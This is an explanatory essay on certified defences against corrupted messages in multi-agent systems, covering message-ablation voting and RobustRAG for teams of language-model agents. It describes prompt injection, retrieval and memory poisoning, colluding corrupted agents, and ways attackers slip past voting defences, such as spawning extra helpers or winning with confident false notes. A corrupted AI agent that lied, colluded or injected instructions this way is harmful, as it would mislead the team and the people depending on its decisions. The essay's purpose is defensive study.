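# Which defences against corrupted messages carry over from multi-agent reinforcement learning to natural language

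## Messages between agents, and what a defence against false ones can promise

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, guided by a numerical reward. Each agent usually sees only part of the environment, so many of these systems also let agents send each other messages. Teams of agents built around large language models are more recent, and they write to each other in ordinary prose. In both kinds of system, an agent that acts on reports from other agents will sometimes act on a false one. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have developed defences against this, some with mathematical proofs, but it is much less clear which of these still work when the messages are in natural language.

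### Messages as numbers, messages as text

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) studied agents that start with no common language. Each agent has a private, partial view of the world, and the team has to develop its own code to solve a shared task. This is hard to learn because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver happens to interpret it correctly and act on it. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later design in which each agent broadcasts its hidden state, the list of internal numbers its neural network has computed so far. The receiver gets the average of these lists as an extra input.

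In other systems, the designers fix the format of the messages by hand. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, simulated ten distributors who stock three products for 300 buyers. At every step each buyer goes to a distributor at random, so a distributor sees the requests of about thirty buyers. It then sends the other nine a message of three numbers, the demand it saw for each product. A distributor's policy (the function that turns what an agent knows into what it does, here a small neural network) takes in six numbers about its own stock and sales and 27 from the other distributors, and outputs three restocking amounts. The messages help because all the buyers' requests follow the same pattern of demand, so a distributor that uses the messages has about ten times as much data as one that ignores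 them.

A language-model agent works from text instead. Software assembles a prompt, the text the model reads before writing, from the agent's instructions, its current task and any messages from other agents. The model then writes an answer, a message to another agent or a command for a computer to carry out. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) points out that a human supervisor can read the messages without decoding them, which is a practical benefit. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication in teams of language-model agents, lists ambiguity as the main drawback of natural language. Some language-model agents do pass internal vectors to each other, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares a dozen methods for doing so. The older defences may need less adaptation for those teams than for teams that exchange plain text.

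These teams can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database while they wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting AI agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production, and even fewer have multi-agent systems at scale. One exception is DBS Bank, which uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, according to *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026).

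### The threat

Suppose each agent in a team of N receives N − 1 messages, up to C of them from corrupted agents. A corrupted agent may send anything, and the receiver does not know which agents are corrupted. Researchers often call this kind of failure "Byzantine". The term covers deliberate attacks, hijacked accounts and plain faults such as a broken sensor, since a fault can do no worse than the worst attack.

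Sun and colleagues add one restriction, that C is less than (N − 1)/2, so that honest messages outnumber corrupted ones. With ten agents and nine messages, C can be at most four. They argue that an attacker has to break into each channel separately, and that someone would probably notice if most of them were compromised. A more basic reason is that if half of the messages support one consistent account and half support another, a receiver with no other information cannot tell which half to believe.

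Papers differ on what else the corrupted agents may do. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that corrupted agents don't coordinate with each other, so as to stay hidden, and that each one acts normally and lies only in its messages, which makes it hard to catch by watching its behaviour. Sun and colleagues allow corrupted senders to collude. It is better to plan for collusion, because a defence that holds against colluding senders also holds against senders that work alone.

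Very simple decision rules fail badly under this threat. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves towards the average of the positions that other agents report. With nine reports, a single liar who misstates a position by 90 kilometres shifts the average by 10 kilometres, and can shift it by any amount by telling a larger lie.

Numeric messages at least limit the kinds of lie an attacker can tell. In another of Sun and colleagues' simulations, where agents search for food, every message consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, and a false one can at worst point to the wrong place. Text has no such limit, so a false message can cite a document that doesn't exist or appeal to a manager's authority. It can also contain an instruction to the receiving model, which reads it in the same prompt as its real instructions.

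In this example, an agent in an accounts department has to decide whether to pay an invoice for €18,400. Nine colleagues, all language-model agents, have looked at the file, and each sends a short paragraph that ends in a recommendation. The bank account on the invoice is not the one the supplier normally uses, so the right decision is to hold the payment. Seven colleagues are honest but can make mistakes. The other two are corrupted and send messages meant to get the invoice paid. In the notation above, N is 10 and C is 2, the same values for which Sun and colleagues set up their defence in the distributor simulation.

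If all seven honest colleagues notice the account number, the recommendations split seven to two for holding, and a simple vote is enough. If three of the seven miss it, their mistaken recommendations add to those of the two corrupted agents, and the split is five to four for paying.

How the team divides its work also matters. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners and found that a common starting point is to split a task into parts and give each agent a specialised role. Some of the systems run several evaluators in parallel and combine their judgements by majority. But in a team of specialists, only one colleague may have checked the bank account, and that colleague can be outvoted even if nobody lies. The distributors don't have this problem, because all ten sample the same demand. The invoice example assumes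 the favourable case, in which all nine colleagues have seen the whole file.

### Certificates, by count and by distance

Many defences are supported only by experiments. Xue and colleagues train a two-stage filter, in which one network flags messages that look malicious and a second tries to restore what the sender would have said. The filter helped in their tests, but they warn that its effectiveness can drop rapidly once attackers know about it and adjust. Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training, a standard remedy in which an attacker and a defender take turns learning against each other. Under attack, agents trained this way did no better than undefended agents, and against the strongest attackers both sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored its messages. Results like these don't establish how a defence will perform against attacks that haven't been tested.

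A certificate is a proof that an output stays within stated limits whatever an attacker of stated power does. Write m for the nine messages as they would have been without any corruption, m′ for the nine that actually arrive, and f for the agent's decision rule. A certificate then has this form:

> For every m′ that the attacker can produce from m, the decision f(m′) lies in a permitted set.

That leaves two sets to define, the possible m′ and the permitted decisions. Certificates differ mostly in how researchers define the first.

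A count-based guarantee covers any case in which at most C of the nine entries in m′ differ from m, whatever those entries contain. Sun and colleagues' own defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble, has a guarantee of this kind. It combines decisions made from different subsets of the messages.

A distance-based guarantee allows all nine messages to change, but the distance between each original message mᵢ and the received message mᵢ′ must stay below a small number ε.

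Suppose a distributor reports demand for 12, 10 and 8 units of the three products. If ε is half a unit per product, an attacker can change each number by at most half a unit, for example to (12.5, 9.5, 8.5), but can do this to all nine reports. Under a count-based limit of two, the attacker can replace this report with (0, 0, 30) and alter one other just as freely, but can't change the remaining seven. Neither guarantee includes the other, because the count-based limit doesn't cover nine slightly wrong reports and the ε limit doesn't cover even one wildly wrong report.

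For vectors, both limits are realistic. Sensor noise changes every reading a little. A careful attacker may also want to keep a false message close to the original so that it doesn't stand out. Xue and colleagues model this by penalising their simulated attacker for the squared distance between the honest message and the false one.

### One replaced word

Most distance-based work on neural networks measures change with one of the ℓp norms, a family of formulas for the length of a vector that includes straight-line distance. Sun and colleagues object that many realistic attacks, such as replacing a word in a sentence, are large by these measures.

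Suppose an honest colleague writes "The account number on this invoice is wrong", and an attacker changes "wrong" to "right". Measuring the distance between the two sentences requires turning them into numbers. The simplest way is to give each word in the dictionary its own coordinate at each position in the sentence, with a 1 for the word that appears there and a 0 for all the others. Changing "wrong" to "right" turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.41.

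Changing "wrong" to "incorrect" also gives a distance of √2, as does any other change of a single word. If ε is below √2, the attacker cannot change any word, and the certificate covers only the original sentence. If ε is √2 or more, the attacker can reverse the meaning of the message. No value of ε therefore allows the harmless synonym while excluding single-word changes that reverse the meaning.

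Finer measures of the distance between texts count changed characters or compare embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together. These measures treat some changes of wording as smaller than others. But a defence needs texts that lie close together to call for the same decision, and swapping only "wrong" for "right" can reverse the decision. A count-based guarantee avoids this problem because changing one word in a message uses up one of the attacker's C messages, just as rewriting a whole paragraph would.

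A second difficulty is that a distance has to be measured from an original message. The attackers in Xue and colleagues' simulation first compute the honest message and then disturb it, and someone who intercepts a message in transit also has an original to alter. But a corrupted language-model agent that writes a false report from scratch has no original. The distance would have to be measured from an imagined report, the one the agent would have written if it were honest, and that report could have been worded in many ways. Counting the corrupted messages does not depend on which wording one imagines.

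### Four questions for every defence

A count-based defence may not carry over to text, because its proof can also rely on things that text lacks. A distance-based defence may still be useful for text in a narrower role. Four questions help to assess each defence.

1. **What quantity does the promise rest on?** For a vote, it is the number of corrupted messages set against the margin, meaning how far the winning answer is ahead. For other defences it may be the spread of the honest values, or the distance that a message has moved.

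2. **Does that quantity exist for text?** Nine paragraphs are as easy to count as nine vectors. Averaging them is another matter, and there is no sentence halfway between "pay the invoice" and "hold the invoice".

3. **Does the proof still go through?** The quantity may exist and the proof still fail. Sun and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed function, so that the same messages always lead to the same action, whereas a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Their vote also depends on knowing when two answers agree. This is trivial when the answers are compass directions. When the answers are paragraphs, some further program has to judge whether two of them amount to the same thing, and that program can be wrong or open to attack itself.

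4. **Does the promise still cover what the user cares about?** A certificate often ties the output to what honest messages would have produced, and honest colleagues can be mistaken. If most of them miss the changed account number, the agent can keep within its guarantee and still pay the fraudster. The permitted set can also be too generous. Suppose some honest colleagues recommend paying nothing and others recommend paying the full €18,400. A guarantee that the payment stays within the range of honest recommendations would then allow a transfer of €9,200, which none of them proposed.

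## The Ablated Message Ensemble and voting over subsets of messages

If an agent feeds all nine of its messages into one neural network, a single false message can be enough to change the decision, because nothing limits how much weight the network gives it. In the Ablated Message Ensemble of Sun and colleagues, the agent instead makes the same decision many times, each time from a small subset of the messages, and then takes a vote. (Ablation means leaving out parts of an input.) A false message can only affect decisions made from subsets that contain it. The defence therefore relies on counting subsets, which makes it a natural first candidate for text.

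### Training and voting

The designers first choose a subset size, k. During training, an agent receives all its messages, but at every step it draws k of them at random and acts on those alone. Training includes no attacks and works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This produces one policy that can act on any k messages.

In use, the agent runs this policy on every subset of k messages. With nine messages and k = 2, there are 36 pairs, so it gets 36 proposed actions. If the actions come from a short list, such as eight directions of movement plus standing still, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If an action consists of numbers, such as amounts to restock, the agent takes the median of the 36 proposals for each number.

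The method relies on Sun and colleagues' assumption that honest messages overlap in content, so that different subsets of them suggest similar actions. This is reasonable for ten distributors who all sample the same demand, but it may not be for a team of language-model agents.

### The counting argument

Write binom(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. An agent with N − 1 messages has binom(N − 1, k) subsets to vote with. If C of the messages are corrupted, binom(N − 1 − C, k) subsets contain honest messages only. Every other subset contains at least one corrupted message, and Sun and colleagues simply concede all of those votes to the attacker. Now suppose that one action gets more votes than the attacker could possibly control:

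> votes for the winner > binom(N − 1, k) − binom(N − 1 − C, k)

At least one of those votes must then have come from an all-honest subset. That is the entire proof. For nine messages, two of them corrupted, the numbers are:

| Subset size k | Subsets | All-honest subsets | Subsets with a corrupted message | Votes the winner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
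| 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 | 50 |

At k = 3, the 35 all-honest subsets fall short of the required 50 even if they all agree, so two corrupted agents can always prevent the winner from meeting the condition. At k = 1 and k = 2, honest agents who agree can meet it on their own.

The agent can check the condition at every decision by counting votes and assuming a value for C, without knowing which senders are corrupted. If the condition fails, the action may still be a good one, because real attackers rarely control every subset they appear in, but the agent can't prove it.

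The proof shows only that the policy would choose the winning action given some subset made up entirely of honest messages. That action may differ from the one the agent would have taken without the attack, and it may be wrong.

The invoice example shows the difference. With k = 1, the agent reads one colleague's message at a time and decides each time whether to pay or hold. If three of the seven honest colleagues have missed the changed bank account, the vote is again five to four for paying. Five is more than two, so the condition holds. The certificate is valid, since three honest messages, each read alone, do lead to payment, but the company still loses €18,400.

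With only two possible answers, the condition always holds at k = 1 and k = 2. The winner gets at least five votes out of nine, or 18 out of 36, and both numbers exceed the votes that two corrupted agents control. The check therefore gives no warning in a pay-or-hold decision.

The same kind of counting gives a stronger guarantee if the margin is large enough. At k = 1, two corrupted messages can each take a vote from one answer and give it to another, which changes the lead by at most four. If hold wins by seven votes to two, its lead is five, so it would also have won with all nine messages honest. If it wins by six to three, the corrupted messages may have changed the result. At k = 2, the two corrupted messages affect 15 of the 36 votes and can change the lead by 30, so the winner would need at least 34 votes, which an attacker can easily prevent. Single messages therefore work much better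 than pairs for proving that the attack made no difference.

Sun and colleagues also extend the certificate from single actions to whole tasks. If the voting condition holds at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total the trained policy could get without an attack when it draws its subsets at random. They suggest estimating this minimum from training runs. But the worst run in training will usually be better than the worst possible run, so the estimate will usually be too high.

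### When the action is a number

For numerical actions the agent needs all-honest subsets to be in the majority:

> binom(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ × binom(N − 1, k)

The median then lies between the lowest and the highest proposal from the all-honest subsets. For example, if three of five proposed driving speeds are honest, at 40, 45 and 50 miles per hour, the median of all five cannot fall below 40 or rise above 50, whatever the other two are.

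For nine messages and C = 2, the condition holds at k = 1 (7 against 4.5) and k = 2 (21 against 18), but fails at k = 3 (35 against 42), so k = 2 is the largest subset size with a guarantee. Sun and colleagues recommend using the largest such size, because a policy that sees more messages does better when nobody is attacking. At k = 1 the condition requires only that a majority of the senders be honest, so with nine messages the ensemble tolerates up to four corrupted ones.

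A range is a weaker promise than membership of a list. Anything between 40 and 50 miles per hour is probably safe if both ends are. But the middle can also be an answer that nobody wants, like the €9,200 transfer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such cases and bound the resulting loss of long-term reward. Under attack, they prove, the expected reward is at least the attack-free value minus

> (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

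Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the permitted range, and ε_P measures how differently two such actions can affect what happens next. V_max is the largest possible long-term value, ignoring sign, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The bound gets loose quickly. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an ε_P of only 0.01 allows a loss of 0.99 × V_max. The bound is informative only when the permitted actions are almost interchangeable or the agent doesn't look far ahead.

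### What happened in the simulations

Sun and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 on the ten distributors and on a task called FoodCollector. In this task, nine agents of different colours each look for food of their own colour on a map with poison and an obstacle. An agent loses half a point at every step until it has eaten its food. Its sensors have a short range, so when it spots another agent's food, it sends that agent the location.

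Some of the attackers followed fixed rules, either sending random extreme values or reporting the most requested product as the least requested. Others were adaptive attackers that Sun and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, with the victim's losses as the reward. All of them targeted a single victim.

With one or two corrupted senders, the victim's reward stayed close to its level without an attack, even against the adaptive attackers, while the undefended agents' reward dropped sharply. With three corrupted senders, the guarantee for numerical actions no longer applies, because fewer than half of the message pairs contain only honest messages (15 of 36 for the distributors and 10 of 28 in FoodCollector). The Ensemble still did better than the undefended and adversarially trained agents.

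Some of this robustness can't come from the vote. In one variant, the agent acted on a single random pair of messages without voting, and in FoodCollector it still got much more reward under attack than an undefended agent. In another experiment, nine agents classified handwritten digits, each seeing a small patch of the image and sharing learned vectors. Performance remained high even when six of the eight incoming messages contained random noise, which left only one clean pair out of 28. A policy trained on two messages probably learns to rely less on any message, which helps whether or not the counting argument applies. This is encouraging for the distributors, but we can infer little from it about a language model, which hasn't gone through this training.

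### Language-model agents with a fixed list of answers

The proof does not depend on what a message contains. A corrupted message may be a vector of extreme values, a forged policy document or an instruction to ignore all other instructions, and in each case it can affect only the subsets that contain it. An earlier workshop version by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, illustrates the threat with sentences. In its example, an attacker changes the warning "Bomb at (3,-1)" to "Gold at (3,-1)", which could lure the receiver into danger. The simulations used vectors, but the counting works the same way for sentences.

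The accounts agent could use the method as it stands. Ordinary software builds 36 prompts, each with the invoice file and two of the nine messages, and the model answers each one with an item from a fixed list. The software then counts the answers. If the model counted them, a single prompt would contain everything again. A general-purpose model can read two messages as easily as nine, so the agent needs no training stage and can choose a different k for every decision.

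Adding a third answer, "ask a human", helps. Suppose 12 of the 21 all-honest pairs lead to "hold" and nine to "ask a human", while all 15 contaminated pairs lead to "pay". "Pay" wins the vote, but its 15 votes fall short of the threshold of 16, so an agent that pays only when the condition holds would withhold payment. The attacker can still cause delays this way, which may be acceptable.

Several conditions have to hold before the arithmetic means anything.

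Each call has to be isolated from the others. If the model keeps a running conversation, or a summary of last week's messages, text from a corrupted agent may already be in every prompt, and then no pair is free of it. The same happens if one call can write to a file that another call reads. Isolation is easy to arrange for the distributors' policy, which is a small network with a few numbers as input, but language-model agents often have long memories and shared files.

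The basic certificate holds even if the model picks its words partly at random, because a winner with 16 votes still has at least one vote from an all-honest pair. The certificate means less in that case, since that one vote may have been a fluke. The stronger guarantee, that the answer would have been the same without the attack, requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Otherwise the vote could change between runs even without an attacker.

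Every sender must have exactly one message in the count, and C must be a believable limit, which it is not in many agent systems. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, points out that agents can join or create new agents during a task. A guarantee that depends on the fraction of bad members is therefore incomplete until someone controls who counts as a member. If a corrupted agent starts three helpers and each sends a message, C rises from one to four.

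An attacker may also alter honest messages in transit. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that sends the same message along several routes. The receiver accepts the message only if more than half of the routes deliver the same digest, a short fingerprint of the text. As long as the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes, the success rate of attacks fell to zero, without any extra language-model use. The system does not help if the sender itself is corrupted, because every route then delivers the same false message.

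The senders also have to write independently. If the honest colleagues read a corrupted colleague's message before writing their own, the attacker may have influenced all nine messages while formally controlling one. Yang and colleagues note that agents with the same underlying model, prompt or source of evidence can also err together. If all nine looked up the supplier in the same falsified database, C is effectively nine.

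### The cost of 36 calls

Running a small neural network 36 times is trivial. A language model would have to read the invoice file 36 times, and if all ten agents defend themselves this way, a round of decisions takes 360 calls. Most other defences for language-model teams need less computation. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) reports that its method doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) a team used per question, while two rival defences multiplied it by 1.4 and 7.7. Those figures cover the whole team's work, so the comparison is rough. Lun and colleagues found that using a language model as a judge cost 35 times as much as their own check.

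The agent can make fewer calls by voting over single messages instead of pairs, which takes nine calls rather than 36. If it uses pairs, it can stop once one answer has 19 of the 36 votes, because the result is then settled. When the pairs are unanimous, this reduces the number of calls from 36 to 19. *EMS* (2026) uses the same idea, calling on voters one after another and stopping when it can.

Sampling subsets at random reduces the number of calls more, and Sun and colleagues give a probabilistic version of the certificate for this method. Suppose the accounts agent draws nine of the 36 pairs at random, which takes nine calls instead of 36, and pays only if at least seven of the sampled pairs lead to payment. An attacker who controls all 15 contaminated pairs can force a payment without the support of an all-honest pair only if the sample includes at least seven contaminated pairs, which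 happens about 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, at least one all-honest pair must support any payment.

That is fine for one invoice, but over 100 invoices, an attacker who tries every time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Sun and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier method for image classification, and it also applies to their own sampled version. Large teams still have little choice but to sample. With 30 agents, three of them corrupted, the largest k that meets the condition for numerical actions is five, which gives 118,755 subsets.

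### The closest tests on language models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested message ablation on the messages that language-model agents send each other. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves a guarantee for language-model agents by perturbing the states they exchange rather than ablating messages. It limits how far an attacker may move those states, so its guarantee is distance-based.

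The nearest experiment concerns an agent's memory. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, studied agents that store notes from past conversations and retrieve them for later questions. An attacker with an ordinary user account can plant a false note. Sharma's defence retrieves 20 notes, draws five of them at random, lets the model answer from those, and repeats this five times. A second model classifies the answers, and the majority classification wins. (The answers are free text, hence the second model.)

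With one false note among the 20, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from between 93 and 100% to 8.0% over 450 trials, against a theoretical limit of 10.4%. In a smaller store, with one false note among 11, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time, against a limit of 41.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from dilution, and a team with nine messages is closer in size to the smaller store. The defence also lowered the share of useful answers to clean questions, from 90% with only cryptographic signatures on the notes to 85% when Sharma combined the signatures with the defence.

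Both measured rates are close to their limits, which assume that the attacker wins every draw that includes the false note. For the rate to be 8.0%, the model must have followed the false note in roughly nine out of ten such draws, even though each also included four genuine notes. Sun and colleagues expected their worst case to be uncommon, because real attackers don't know enough to control every subset they appear in. Sharma's results suggest that the worst case may be fairly common with text, because a confident false statement can be enough to win a draw.

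### How many colleagues must know the decisive fact

In the invoice example, reading messages in pairs instead of singly might protect the company. Suppose the model votes to hold the payment whenever either message in a pair mentions the changed account number, and votes to pay otherwise. With four informed colleagues, 26 of the 36 pairs contain at least one of them, so "hold" wins 26 to 10, whereas it lost 4 to 5 at k = 1.

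This assumes that a true and specific observation always outweighs whatever a corrupted agent writes next to it. If the corrupted message always outweighs the observation, only the all-honest pairs can lead to "hold", and the vote ties at 18 each. The table shows how many honest colleagues must have noticed the account number for "hold" to win outright. As before, there are nine messages, two of them corrupted, and honest colleagues who missed the account number recommend paying.

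| Subset size k | If the true observation always convinces the model | If a corrupted message always overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | "Hold" cannot win |

Larger subsets let a few well-informed colleagues prevail, but only if the model can tell a good reason from an invented one. They give two liars with an equally striking story the same advantage. Sharma's results are a reason to use the right-hand column for planning.

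A single informed colleague loses in every row. That colleague's message appears in eight of the 36 pairs at k = 2 and 28 of the 84 triples at k = 3, well below the thresholds of 16 and 50. Choosing another k doesn't help, because one honest message appears in as many subsets as one corrupted message. Any counting threshold high enough to block a single corrupted message therefore also blocks a single honest message containing a decisive fact.

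Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report experimental evidence of this drawback in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. They tested the Ensemble on three tasks with five agents each, including one in which every agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, and has to guide the others. The Ensemble gave some protection against attacks but performed badly when there was no attack, which lowered its overall results. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from getting "exclusive information". Their own defence weighs each message by how reliable it seems given what the receiver has observed. It performed better, though without a certificate, and they concede that it also struggles when messages carry unique information, because the receiver then has little to check them against.

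This situation is common in language-model teams with specialised roles, and researchers have built tests around it using the "hidden profile" from social psychology. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which the facts all agents share favour a wrong option, but the agents' private facts together point to the right one. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the HiddenBench benchmark has 65 such tasks and describes existing methods as only a partial solution.

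Voting over subsets is very poorly suited to such a task. If the right answer depends on three facts held by three different colleagues, no pair of the nine messages contains all three, and only one of the 84 triples does. An agent that votes over pairs would then choose the wrong option by 36 votes to none, even though every message is honest and the certificate still holds.

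## RobustRAG and voting when the answers are free text

Votes are hard to count when the answers are free text, because software has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. Suppose an agent asks nine colleagues to name the highest mountain. A program that compares strings would count "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers. If seven honest colleagues each worded their reply differently, they would lose to two liars who both wrote "Mount Fuji". The accounts agent can avoid this by using a fixed list of replies when the question has one, but nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with an invoice.

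The most fully worked solution comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from the web or a database and a language model uses them to answer a question. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant a false passage. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues first published in 2024, was the first defence against such passages to come with a certificate. In a team of agents, a message from an untrusted agent takes the place of a passage from an untrusted site. As in the Ensemble with k = 1, the model answers once for each passage, so a false passage can spoil only one answer. Combining the answers is the difficult part, and RobustRAG has two methods for it.

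### Counting keywords

The first method counts keywords instead of whole answers. The model answers the question from each passage separately, replying "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. Software discards those replies and extracts keywords from the rest: nouns, names, numbers, adjectives, adverbs and symbols, plus phrases made of neighbouring keywords. Each keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it, so a false passage can raise any count by at most one. The software then drops keywords whose counts fall below a threshold, and the model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the remaining keywords instead of the passages. In the mountain example, "Everest" gets seven votes even if the honest replies are all worded differently.

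For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the number of answers, with a maximum of three. With ten answers it is two, which a single false passage can't reach. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold drops to one, and a single false passage can then put any word on the list.

To see how the certificate works, suppose the accounts agent asks what is wrong with the invoice and keeps any keyword that appears in at least three of the nine answers. The two corrupted colleagues can add at most two to any count. Here are four of the keywords:

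| Keyword | Honest answers that contain it | Highest count the attacker can produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| account | 5 | 7 | Always kept |
| address | 2 | 4 | Attacker decides |
| date | 1 | 3 | Attacker decides |
| urgent | 0 | 2 | Never kept |

If these are the only keywords, there are four possible lists: "account" alone, with "address", with "date", or with both. A tester can run the model on all four. If every final answer reports a problem with the account, the corrupted colleagues could not have changed that result, whatever they wrote. Xiang and colleagues make the answers repeatable by having the model always choose the most probable next word. Each additional word under the attacker's control doubles the number of lists. With more than 15 such words, or more than 32,768 lists, RobustRAG treats the certification as failed.

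This calculation requires the honest messages and the correct answer, so it can measure how robust the defence is on test questions. The accounts agent can't run it on a live invoice because it doesn't know which colleagues are honest. The Ensemble's voting condition works on live decisions but doesn't guarantee that they are correct, whereas RobustRAG certifies a test question only if every possible final answer is right.

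### Adding probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before it writes each one. In RobustRAG's second method, the model computes these probabilities separately for each passage, using the question, that passage and the answer so far. Software then adds up each token's probabilities across all the passages and appends the token with the highest total. Because every passage contributes to the same answer, the method doesn't produce nine differently worded ones.

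Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, two corrupted messages can add at most 2 to any token's total. Suppose the answer so far is "The payment should be", and the seven honest messages give "held" a total of 5.6 and "made" a total of 1.2. If both corrupted messages put all their weight on "made", its total is still only 3.2. A lead of more than 2 is therefore safe, and if the top token has such a lead at every step, the attacker can't change the answer.

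But the lead can also be small just because the same answer can be worded in several ways, which is the Everest problem at the level of single tokens. Suppose all seven honest messages report that the account number is wrong. After "The account number is", the totals might be 2.6 for "wrong", 2.4 for "not" and 2.0 for "incorrect". The corrupted messages can't make "correct" win, because it can't get above 2.0. But "wrong" leads by only 0.2, so the certification fails even though the honest colleagues agree.

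RobustRAG can partly remedy this by requiring the top token to have a minimum lead. If no token does, the model uses the token it would have chosen without any passages, which an attacker can't influence. This works well for words that follow from the rest of the sentence, but at the word that decides whether to pay, it means ignoring all nine colleagues.

The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't try it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI's interface would have required a separate call for every token.

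### How much RobustRAG can certify

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, models from around 2023 that are weak by current standards. They took ten passages per question from Google Search and assumed that one was false. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, with an ordinary vote for multiple choice and keyword counting for everything else. A language model scored the biographies out of 100, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

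| Task | No passages | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 9 | 81 | 71 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 8 | 71 | 38 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 30 | 61 | 26 |
| Biographies | 59.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news. On the short-answer version, ordinary retrieval had no certified accuracy and got 69% right without an attack, so the defence did not lower accuracy in normal use. Certified accuracy was 71% when the answers were items on a list and 38% when they were free text, which gives a rough idea of how much of the guarantee is lost with free text.

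Certified accuracy assumes the worst possible attack, and RobustRAG did much better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran. With Llama 2 and ordinary retrieval, planted instructions succeeded 97% of the time on RealtimeQA and 93% on Natural Questions. Keyword counting reduced these rates to 12% and 10%.

A model that ignores every passage is immune to false ones, so its ordinary score, shown in the "no passages" column, is also a certified score. On Natural Questions and the biographies, Mistral would have had a better guarantee by ignoring the passages. RobustRAG's certificate is valuable where the model can't already know the answer, as with recent news and probably invoices.

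The figures in the table are somewhat too favourable for teams of agents, because they cover only attacks in which a false passage replaces the lowest-ranked of the ten. An attacker who takes over an agent may be able to choose the best-informed one. When Xiang and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace any one passage, certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% for short answers and from 71% to 59% for multiple choice.

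### Long answers and the missing "not"

On the biographies, Mistral scored 78.4 with ordinary retrieval and 64.8 with keyword counting, partly because a list of keywords contains much less information than several paragraphs of text. The certificate is also worse for longer answers, because they contain more words with middling counts, and each of these doubles the number of lists to check.

Adding probabilities has a similar problem, because a single token without a safe lead can invalidate the certificate for the whole answer. If each token had a 99% chance of a safe lead, independently of the others, a 100-token answer would have a 37% chance of being certified. A high minimum lead prevents such failures, but more of the text is then generated without using the passages. Some of this method's certified scores for biographies are estimates, because Xiang and colleagues checked a random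 sample of 100 possible answers when there were too many to check them all.

Keyword counting has a more basic flaw that can cause errors in decisions like the accounts agent's, even without an attacker. The extractor drops verbs and the word "not", which its grammar software classifies as a particle. "The account number is correct" and "The account number is not correct" therefore produce the same keywords. If all seven honest colleagues write the second sentence, the final prompt contains "account number" and "correct", and the model may well conclude that the invoice is fine. Similarly, "Hold the payment" and "Release the payment" both become "payment".

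Adding "not" to the keywords wouldn't help much, because nobody could tell from an alphabetical list which word it belonged to. Asking for answers that don't need a "not", such as "mismatch" or "match", would be better, but that nearly returns to a fixed list of answers. The second method keeps "not" because it is a token like any other.

The scoring can miss this kind of error. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer, so "It is not Everest" would be marked correct when the reference answer is "Everest". Such cases are probably rare for questions about names and dates, but a test set of pay-or-hold decisions would need a stricter check.

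### Facts that only make sense together

Like the Ensemble, RobustRAG can't combine facts that the model never reads together. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and running RobustRAG on each part, which would work if the agent knows which parts to ask about.

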